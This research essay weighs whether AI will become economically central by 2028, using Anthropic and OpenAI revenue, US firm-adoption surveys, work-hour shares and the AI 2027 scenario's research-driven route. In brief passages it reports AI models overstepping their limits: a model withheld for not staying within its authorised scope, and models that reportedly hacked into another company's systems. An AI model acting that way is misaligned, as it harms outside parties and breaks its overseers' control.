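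OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and its growth came partly from what Dina calls "aggressive price cuts". To break even without cutting costs, it would have had to more than double its prices and keep all its customers. Much of the spending may be on research, so current prices could still cover the cost of serving customers. But if OpenAI has to raise prices to satisfy investors, some of today's use will probably disappear.

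### Why Anthropic's net loss says little about demand

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. Observer reports that roughly $94.3 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic had raised billions this way from backers such as Amazon and Google.

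Suppose an investor lends a company $10 million on a note that converts into shares currently worth $10 million. If the shares rise fivefold, the note is worth $50 million. Accounting rules treat the note as debt, so the company records a $40 million loss even though it has paid out no money. Much of Anthropic's net loss arose this way, because investors thought highly of its prospects. Its operating losses, which do depend on what customers pay, were about $1.3 billion over the nine months, or 4% of revenue.

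### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power from them. Both companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and they kept about 16% of the revenue from those sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which supply chips or computing power, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its stock-market listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

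Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as a sale. If Google invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends it on Google's computers, Google's sales rise by $10 billion, but Anthropic's don't. Anthropic's revenue would rise only if its investors also bought Claude. The cloud companies do buy it, but no single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue this year.

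Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. According to thezvi, it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year, though Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, points out that this was partly due to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. Investors' money therefore explains little of Anthropic's revenue so far, except perhaps revenue from customers who are themselves funded by investors.

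Anthropic's future spending commitments are the larger risk. By 10 November, it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. In the third quarter, its computing costs were about 58% of revenue. For $70.7 billion to be the same share of revenue, Anthropic would need about $122 billion over the year, 50% more than its October run rate. This comparison is rough because payments and accounting expenses can fall in different years.

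Some of the contracts are flexible. Anthropic can end its lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, for example, though its $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. But Franzen notes that many customers have made no long-term commitment, while Anthropic may have to pay for computers it doesn't use. Anthropic's commitments are good evidence of how much demand it expects, but not that customers will want that much.

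### Prices and the volume of use

Developers usually charge for models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. For customers who pay by use,

revenue = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose that in the first year customers give a model 100 tasks, each using 10,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens. In the second year they give it 200 tasks, each using 50,000 tokens because the model now works through more steps, and the price falls to $3 per million. Tokens rise tenfold, revenue triples from $10 to $30, and the number of tasks doubles. Revenue growth therefore understates the growth in tokens and overstates the growth in tasks. If the longer tasks are also more valuable, the amount of useful work more than doubles.

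Morningstar reports that customers are using more tokens per task as agents complete more steps. Prices are also falling, but Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by only 3.4%, so most of the change in its revenue that quarter came from volume and the mix of models customers chose. The 41% fall in prices that Ramp recorded between March and August was much larger.

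Usage can grow much faster than revenue when customers don't pay for each token. Text from ChatGPT Enterprise grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, compared with growth of roughly 2.5-fold in OpenAI's total quarterly revenue. The two figures cover different things, since most of OpenAI's users are not enterprise customers, but they show how much revenue could understate the growth of use in one part of the business.

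Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, could even cause frontier developers' revenue to fall while AI use rises. In another invented case, a firm pays a frontier developer $1 each for 100 tasks. A year later, it pays the developer 60 cents each for 100 harder tasks and runs 200 simple ones on an open model at 5 cents each. The firm now uses AI for three times as many tasks, but the developer's revenue from the firm has fallen by 40%. A fall in frontier developers' revenue would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped spreading, unless the use of open models fell too.

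### Revenue, output and value to users

The combined October run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $131 billion, was 0.11% of world output. The share is larger when the comparison is limited to work that AI might do. Anthropic's prospectus put the economic value of knowledge workers' output in 2025 at $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the run rate is about 0.3% of that. Anthropic had an interest in a large estimate because it was telling investors how big its market could become. Knowledge workers are also probably paid less than the value they produce. If they are paid half of it, the run rate is about 0.7% of their pay.

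These percentages understate how much work AI does, because customers wouldn't buy AI if it cost as much as the work it replaced. If developers charge a fifth of the work's value, $131 billion in revenue corresponds to about $655 billion of work, or 1.6% of Anthropic's total for knowledge work. Revenue equal to 1% of world output would then correspond to about $6 trillion of work, or 15% of that total. But if competition pushed the price down to a twentieth of the work's value, AI could do the same 15% and bring in only $300 billion a year, a quarter of the revenue that would count as economically central.

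Users may already gain much more than they pay. American workers estimated in the first half of 2026 that AI saved them 2.2% of their working hours. For 160 million workers earning an average of, say, $70,000, that time would be worth about $250 billion a year. The two developers' combined worldwide run rate was about $55 billion at the end of March. But the estimate of saved time may be too high, and most executives had not yet noticed any gain.

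ITPro cites a poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. In the poll, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut it off the next day. If that were true, AI would be worth far more to these companies than they pay for it. But this is hard to believe of so many companies when executives use AI for an hour or two a week. Some may have been thinking of the disruption of switching suppliers, which could be serious even if AI did a modest share of the work.

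Revenue also leaves out developers' use of their own models. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, since April 2026, Anthropic's monthly internal use of Claude has been worth more, at the prices it charges customers, than its spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Customer prices probably overstate its value, because employees who don't pay for each request will make some that a customer wouldn't. Still, the value of at least one company's AI use is now comparable to its wage bill.

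## Whether slow adoption would count against a fast scenario

If Anthropic is in the BTOS sample, it counts as just one firm that uses AI, yet some fast scenarios depend mostly on what happens inside it and a few similar companies.

AI could transform the world quickly through wide adoption, with developers selling it to firms of every kind and those firms giving it a growing share of their work. It could also do so through research, if a few developers use AI to build better AI and the gains compound until their systems are far more capable than anything on the market. The research route doesn't require wide adoption, only enough revenue or investment to pay for the computers.

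### Which route the forecasters rely on

Kokotajlo and colleagues rely mainly on the research route. In their scenario, OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research and keeps the best ones to itself. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, which can triple the speed of the company's algorithmic progress (finding better ways to turn computing power into capable models). It also keeps the next model, Agent-3, in-house. Customers wait until July for Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version, and by then OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month.

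Adoption outside the company is patchy for most of this time. The personal-assistant agents of 2025 struggle to attract users, and in late 2026 bureaucracy slows the US Department of Defense's attempts to use OpenBrain's models. A survey that found light use at the end of 2026 would therefore fit the scenario quite well. After the release of Agent-3-mini, though, new apps flood the market and companies almost stop hiring programmers. If developers released a comparable model and nothing similar happened, that would count against the scenario as written.

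Revenue matters in the scenario because it helps pay for computing power. In 2026, OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion and computing costs of $40 billion, so investors have to cover the difference. Dean's supplement gives a higher revenue figure of $45 billion. In June 2027 the company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for experiments. To keep this going, it needs customers who spend a lot, but they could all be in a few industries.

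*Comments on “AI 2027”* calls the scenario's revenue of $140 billion in 2027 implausible, because OpenAI didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The objection was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $81 billion by October 2026, and OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027. Revenue has grown this much while three quarters of American firms still don't report using AI.

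Adoption matters even less in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model predicts progress from computing power, human labour and the degree to which AI automates coding and the choice of experiments. The share of firms using AI is not an input. The leading developer's revenue is, but the forecasters gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's own programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time left until AI fully automates coding is

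months = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at full automation, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for D, which give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The result would be the same even if hospitals and banks didn't use AI during that time, as long as someone kept paying for the computers.

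### What low adoption would rule out

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is

P(evidence if hypothesis A is true) / P(evidence if hypothesis B is true)

To update their beliefs, people multiply this ratio by the odds they gave A over B before seeing the evidence. If A and B make the evidence equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

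Suppose that fewer than 40% of American firms use AI at the end of 2027. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of seeing under 40% | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| Fast change through sales | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Fast change through research | 25% | 80% | 28% |

Low adoption would count against a fast scenario, but how strongly depends on the scenario's route. The evidence favours slow diffusion over the sales route by 3 to 1, but over the research route by only 1.1 to 1. The total probability of fast change falls from 50% to 38%, entirely because of the sales route.

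The 80% in the last row is open to dispute. Someone who thinks developers must sell their best models widely to afford the next generation of computers might put it at 50%, which would raise the ratio to 1.8. People who predicted a sales boom that never came also shouldn't use the research route to excuse their failed prediction. That route can be tested too, mainly by checking whether developers use AI heavily in their research and whether their models improve faster as a result.

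### How far developers are ahead of their customers

By their own account, AI developers already use AI far more than their customers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, Claude Code made 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article's weekly totals, 2.6 million commits out of 275 million, would put that share below 1%. Both figures are far below 80%, though the comparison is rough because other tools also write code for GitHub and a commit can be any length.

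Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check.

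OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

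For comparison, Americans use generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. Part of the gap is between programmers and everybody else, since Anthropic finds that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it. There is a similar gap among scientists, as AI researchers make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of research sessions in Claude Code, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*. Use is therefore heaviest in the occupations that matter most to the research route.

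### Whether internal use speeds up AI progress

Heavy use doesn't prove that research is going faster. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much as they would without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

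Researchers at METR disagree about how to interpret such numbers. Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much research per person, if the code is as good and as concise as before. He stresses that this is his own view and that some colleagues reject it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

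METR's November study measured the pace of progress more directly. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to account for other sources of uncertainty. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant.

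These estimates allow a rough comparison with AI 2027, which assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 and affects only algorithms, it has made algorithmic progress faster by a factor of

1 + (0.8 × 0.9) / 0.5 ≈ 2.4

In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule. METR's wider range is 1.5 to 4.2, which could put Anthropic anywhere from almost a year behind the scenario to slightly ahead of it.

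METR warned that the index of test scores behind the 1.9 covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions, saying the details could show others how to go faster.

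### How withheld models widen the gap

Customers can adopt only the models that developers let them use. In April 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly, although the model led on 17 of the 18 tests the company had run. Anthropic's own staff were using it. OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

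Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. If its staff get each model six months before customers do, they can hand over tasks about 2.8 times as long as customers can (2^(6/4)). This delay probably has little effect on the share of firms that use AI, since a firm that wants help with emails can use last year's model. The delay is more likely to reduce revenue and depth of use, because the customers who miss out are those with the hardest work.

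However, a withheld model widens the gap only if the developer uses it, and an agent that strays outside its instructions is risky inside a laboratory too. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

That incident also shows that AI can affect firms that never adopted it. Mythos Preview is a more welcome example. It found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding such flaws in important software. Other organisations have to patch them, and doing that quickly enough became the hard part.

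### Bottlenecks inside and outside the laboratory

People who hold the slow-diffusion view can reply that research organisations have bottlenecks too. Anthropic's staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have more ideas than they can pursue. The gap between feeling 12 times as fast and making progress about twice as fast is what one would expect if AI had sped up only some parts of the work.

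Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks exist. In their scenario, the copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and someone has to choose which experiments to run. Later models in the scenario overcome this through better research judgement. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will acquire that judgement and how much it can achieve with limited computing power. Independent reviewers rejected research papers by frontier agents, which gives some reason for doubt.

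In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts feared dramatic acceleration, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing research software. They disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but the report still calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Surveys of ordinary firms would be a poor way to anticipate such a surprise.

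A laboratory breakthrough produces economic power only if other organisations use it. Anthropic concedes that AI capable of improving itself would not immediately change how industry produces things. Some military uses need much wider adoption than others. To run its logistics with AI, an army has to change how thousands of people work, whereas a small team with access to one model could carry out cyberattacks. In AI 2027, officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, which needs almost no diffusion.

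If adoption and depth of use stay low through 2028, people who hold the slow-diffusion view will be right that AI has not become economically central by then, however good the unreleased models are. But this would not show that AI progress had stalled, or rule out that a few developers had gained dangerous capabilities.

Supporters of the fast-transformation view could still expect a sudden change that starts in the laboratories. But they could not use Anthropic's internal figures to argue that hospitals and banks will soon reorganise around AI, because an AI company's users are unusually skilled and don't have to wait for a product. They would also have to become much less confident that change will start in the laboratories if developers kept handing more of their research to AI but their models improved no faster than before.

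## Curves through 2028 that would fit each view

Neither side has published a year-by-year forecast of both adoption and revenue up to 2028. Extending current growth rates gives a rough substitute, which can be checked against published forecasts. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are calculations unless a named company or forecaster published them.

### The share of firms using AI

The simplest path for firms is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. On the current BTOS question, adoption rose from about 18% at the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve's figure, to about 22% in mid-August 2026. Two points are enough to fix the steepness:

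k = [ln(0.22/0.78) − ln(0.18/0.82)] / (8/12) ≈ 0.38 a year

The curve reaches about 41% of firms by the end of 2028. But adoption has sped up since August. A curve through the first and latest results on the broader question, 17.3% and 25.0%, reaches 49% by the same date. The six-survey average rose faster than that curve in the twelve weeks to 4 October 2026, and growth from 25.0% at this faster pace would take adoption to 57%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rose from around 30% to 40.7% in about eight months, and growth at that pace would take adoption among these firms to about 77%.

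Adoption could also level off well below 100%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI last winter. If ordinary firms never overtake these heavy users, 60% is a reasonable guess for a lower ceiling. The same calculation then uses ln(f/(0.6 − f)):

| Growth extended | k with 100% ceiling | End 2027, 100% ceiling | End 2027, 60% ceiling | End 2028, 100% ceiling | End 2028, 60% ceiling |
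|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, 18% to 22% in eight months | 0.38 | 32% | 31% | 41% | 38% |
| All firms, 17.3% to 25.0% in fifty weeks | 0.49 | 37% | 35% | 49% | 43% |
| All firms, pace of the six-survey average in the twelve weeks to 4 October 2026 | 0.63 | 41% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| Firms with at least 250 employees | 0.71 | 62% | 54% | 77% | 58% |

For all firms, the choice of ceiling changes the 2027 figure by three points at most. It matters much more for large firms, because they are already two thirds of the way to a 60% ceiling. That ceiling is probably too low for them, since the heaviest users among them had nearly reached it a year ago.

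The 49% has a sampling error of about three points either way, much less than the 16-point gap between the slowest and fastest curves for all firms. The large-firm figure is much less certain because each average comes from about 1,050 replies. Even if the logistic curve is exactly right, its 90% range for the end of 2028 is about 65% to 86%.

The longer record best supports the middle curve. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group notes that adoption under the old, narrower question rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. That gives a steepness of about 0.5 over twenty months, almost the same as under the new question. Growth around this average has been uneven. The middle curve puts adoption at about 21.7% in mid-June 2026, but MarketWatch's *One in five U.S. companies is now using AI* (2026) reports an actual figure of 20.6%. A curve fitted only to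 the few months before November 2025, when Mint reported falling use at the largest businesses, might have predicted a decline.

Firms' expectations of their AI use are a useful check on these curves, but only for the next six months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that these expectations have come within two percentage points of actual use on average.

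Executives who looked further ahead were more cautious. Those in *Firm Data on AI* expected use to rise from 69% to 75% of firms over three years, as @IT reports. That is a steepness of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the British firms in the same study over the previous year. Either adoption is about to slow abruptly or the executives are underestimating how fast it will grow.

All the curves are fast by historical standards. Goldschlag cites census figures in which the share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. On the middle curve, the share of firms using AI makes almost the same climb in a little over two years. If AI spread only as fast as computers did, it would reach 29% of firms by the end of 2028. The comparison is loose because one figure counts workers and the other counts firms, but that alone can't easily explain a fivefold difference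 in speed. People who expect slow diffusion therefore have to argue that firms' use of AI will stay shallow, rather than rely on the adoption rate.

### Combined revenue

The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was roughly $131 billion at the end of October 2026, ignoring differences in how the two companies count sales. With an annual growth factor of F, the run rate 26 months later, at the end of 2028, is

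R = $131 billion × F^(26/12)

| Annual growth factor | End 2027 | End 2028 | End 2028 as a share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $210 billion | $315 billion | 0.3% |
| 2 | $294 billion | $588 billion | 0.5% |
| 3, then 2, then 1.5 | $441 billion | $841 billion | 0.7% |
| 3 | $472 billion | $1.4 trillion | 1.2% |
| 4.1 | $680 billion | $2.8 trillion | 2.4% |

The last row continues the AI Futures Project's trend. The Project's original line reached only $1.4 trillion at the end of 2028. It implied about $65 billion for October 2026, half of what the two companies had by then. Because revenue is so far ahead of that line, it can now reach $1.4 trillion by the same date by tripling each year.

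The middle row follows You and Bye's description of how a new industry normally matures, with revenue first tripling each year, then doubling, then growing by half. They don't say when each stage would begin. The row's one-year stages, the first starting in October 2026, are an assumption. Even with this slowdown, the two companies would have more than six times their present revenue.

The combined run rate has to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year to pass the 1% threshold for "economically central", about $1.2 trillion, by the end of 2028. If a stricter way of counting sales lowered the starting figure by a fifth, the required factor would rise only to 3.1.

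### What companies and banks expect

OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its 2026 figure, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In February it expected about $62 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The new projection looks demanding because OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely moved since September. For 2027 revenue to reach $105 billion, the run rate would have to start growing immediately by a factor of about 3.2 a year and end 2027 near $180 billion.

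The most detailed published forecast of Anthropic's revenue comes from Goldman Sachs. Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the 2030 figure at about $685 billion, including $586 billion from business customers. Neither report gives a figure for 2028, but growth at a constant rate from 2027 to 2029 would put it at about $245 billion. Anthropic's own 2028 projection, made in August or earlier, was lower, at $190–200 billion, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026).

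Goldman Sachs was helping to sell Anthropic's shares when it made this forecast, so it had a reason to be optimistic. It also led SpaceX's listing in June, and had predicted beforehand that revenue at SpaceX's AI division would grow from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030, according to El Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار* (2026). The brokerage New Street Research is somewhat more cautious about Anthropic and forecasts revenue of $505 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* (2026). The research firm New Constructs is far more sceptical, and valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of the value its bankers were proposing.

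Still, forecasts for Anthropic have so far been much too low. The first two rows of this table come from CNA's *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* and The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025):

| Date of report | Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | – | $12 billion, or $34.5 billion at best | – |
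| November 2025 | Anthropic | $15.2 billion | $38.9 billion | $70 billion |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | – | – | $190–200 billion |
| November 2026 | Goldman Sachs | $52 billion | $136 billion | about $245 billion (interpolated) |

By the end of June, Anthropic had passed the November 2025 projection for the whole of 2026. Goldman's figure for 2026 also looks slightly low, because Anthropic would exceed it just by keeping up October's pace until December.

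These forecasts are for booked revenue, so they have to be converted to run rates before they can be compared with the growth rates. OpenAI's $105 billion and Goldman's $136 billion add up to $241 billion for 2027, which implies combined growth by a factor of about 2.4 a year from October 2026. There is no recent figure from OpenAI for 2028, but if its revenue grew after 2027 by a factor of about 1.65 a year, as its February forecasts imply, it would book about $175 billion that year. Adding either forecast for Anthropic gives combined booked revenue of $370–420 billion for 2028 and a combined run rate of roughly $500–590 billion at the end of the year.

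Even forecasts that many investors consider wildly optimistic put the two companies at only about half the 1% threshold at the end of 2028. On the same assumptions, the companies would reach it in about 2030. But the forecasts have been wrong by enough to change this conclusion. Anthropic's projection for 2028 rose by a factor of 2.8 between November 2025 and August 2026. If its 2028 revenue were 2.8 times the interpolated $245 billion, the two companies together would book about $860 billion that year, which matches growth by a factor of 3 a year.

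Limited computing power is one reason to doubt another surprise of that size. New Street expects Anthropic's capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 by the end of the decade, which would mean about 12 at the end of 2028 if it grows by the same percentage each year. If OpenAI had the same amount, the two companies would need about $49 billion of revenue per gigawatt to reach $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue is now about $16 billion per gigawatt. Either more efficient models or higher prices for more valuable work could triple that figure, but New Street expects it to be almost unchanged in 2030.

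Money is another constraint. Goldman expects Anthropic's operations and investments to consume $65.7 billion of cash in 2027, and not to bring in more than they consume until 2030. New Street thinks cloud companies and suppliers will finance most of the new capacity, so growth would depend on their willingness to keep lending and building.

### Hours of work

The best forecasts of depth come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys 339 specialists from industry, universities and government. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, but the forecast is the panel's.

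The same panel expected 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to the description of the prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The market will normally be settled by the survey that Bick and colleagues run, so the panel's forecasts are directly comparable with the 6.3% that the survey found for the first half of 2026. The panel's figure for 2025 was almost certainly too low, because the share had already reached 4.1% in late 2024. If the share keeps growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year, it will be about 10% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2028. The panel's path from 8% to 18% implies nearly the same growth rate.

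The market's own forecast is less certain, and the market is small and uses play money. Its median for 2027 is just under 10%, but it puts the chance that the share will exceed 15% at 28%.

The hours test for "economically central" requires people to use AI for "a large share" of work hours. A quarter is a reasonable minimum, since the average employee would then spend ten hours of a 40-hour week with AI. To reach 25% by the end of 2028, the share would have to grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year, passing 15% at the end of 2027.

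### Ranges that fit each view

The table compares the slow-diffusion view with the sales version of the fast-transformation view. It leaves out the research version because that version is compatible with low figures in every row.

| Measure | Latest value | Date | Fits the slow view | Fits neither clearly | Fits the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (BTOS) | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 | End 2027 | 25–42% | 42–50% | over 50% |
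| | | End 2028 | 25–57% | 57–70% | over 70% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees (BTOS) | 40.7%, average to 4 October 2026 | End 2027 | 41–65% | 65–75% | over 75% |
| | | End 2028 | 41–80% | 80–90% | over 90% |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3%, first half of 2026 | End 2027 | under 11% | 11–15% | over 15% |
| | | End 2028 | under 15% | 15–25% | over 25% |
| Combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI | $131 billion, 31 October 2026 | End 2027 | under $240 billion | $240–430 billion | over $430 billion |
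| | | End 2028 | under $400 billion | $400 billion to $1.2 trillion | over $1.2 trillion |

The fast ranges for hours and revenue follow from the two thresholds for "economically central", with the 2027 figures on a steady path towards them. The upper limits of the slow ranges are a matter of judgement, since Narayanan and Kapoor have not named any. The revenue limit is based on reading "far below 1% of world output" as less than a third of 1%. If the limit were half of 1%, the banks' forecasts would support the slow view.

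The ranges for firms are the loosest. The slow range for all firms covers every curve that continues at a pace seen this year. The fast range requires the curve to steepen to about 0.9 a year, nearly double the average since November 2025. Even a result above 70% would be weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor if use stayed shallow. The margin of error for large firms is so wide that their row could mislead more than it helps. A fall in either adoption rate would fit neither view, since both expect AI to keep spreading.

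The table omits user counts because both sides accept that access spreads quickly. OpenAI's target of 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, which The Decoder also reported, requires growth by a factor of only about 1.2 a year. Whether ChatGPT hits that target or misses it by half a billion users would not show which side is right about the economy.

### Which measure separates the views first

Revenue should separate the two views earliest. By the end of June 2027, it would be at most about $185 billion in the slow range and at least about $260 billion in the fast range. That 40% gap is wider than the 17% difference that cloud partners' fees made to Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly accounts will also arrive sooner than surveys of working time and involve less guesswork.

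You and Bye suggest a similar checkpoint. They argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and test scores keep improving, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its capabilities stop improving then. The slowest path that reaches 1% of world output by the end of 2028 passes about $307 billion in the same month. But Anthropic's growth almost stopped in August and September 2026 and then recovered, so a weak summer in 2027 should count for little until that autumn's figures are available.

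A low result would be more informative than a high one. If the combined run rate were still under $240 billion at the end of 2027, it would have to grow at least fivefold in 2028 to reach the threshold, which would be faster than in any calendar year since 2023. The sales version of the fast view would then be very unlikely to hold for 2028, though it could still hold for 2030. A run rate above $430 billion would be weaker evidence against the slow view, because most of the extra money might still come from software companies.

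Hours of work would be the more decisive test, but a slower one. By mid-2027 the limits of the slow and fast ranges would differ by only about two and a half percentage points. The survey can detect a change of that size if people interpret its questions the same way each time, but its estimate of the level is much less certain.

### Outcomes that both sides could claim

Suppose the combined run rate is $1.2 trillion at the end of 2028, but people still use AI in only 13% of work hours. Supporters of the fast view could say that AI has passed the test they set. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that most offices work much as they did before, and that a few industries have just spent a lot.

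The fast side would have the stronger case in that argument. Assuming about 30 million programmers and a salary of $50,000, revenue of $1.2 trillion would be $40,000 per programmer, or four fifths of that salary. Programmers' use alone could hardly justify that much spending, so either agents would be doing a lot of unattended work in other occupations, or firms would be building AI into products that many people paid for. The slow side's reply would be convincing only if much of the revenue came from AI companies still spending their investors' money.

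The opposite case is wide use with flat revenue. Goldman Sachs's small-business alumni are already close to it. Of those who use AI, 63% use it every day, but 73% use free tools or spend less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Ten million firms paying $100 a month would bring in $12 billion a year, less than a tenth of the two developers' present run rate. If 70% of American firms used AI in 2028 and combined revenue were still about $200 billion, the slow side would attribute the flat revenue to shallow adoption, and the fast side to competition that had lowered prices.

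The share of working hours in which people use AI would help settle what flat revenue means. If that share were more than a quarter, often through cheap open models, AI would be economically central despite the flat revenue, and the slow side would have been wrong about how quickly work changes. If it were only 10% or 13%, low prices would be a poor explanation for the flat revenue, because people would have had every chance to use more AI and chosen not to.

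The published forecasts, together with the middle curve for firms, imply that at the end of 2028 about half of American firms will use AI, people will use it in about 12% or 13% of work hours, and Anthropic and OpenAI will have a combined revenue run rate of $500–590 billion. The adoption and hours figures would fit the slow view, and revenue would fall between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that AI was not yet central to the economy. But if revenue were still doubling every year, it would pass 1% of world output around the end of 2029, and people who had predicted that it would do so in 2028 would have been wrong by about a year.
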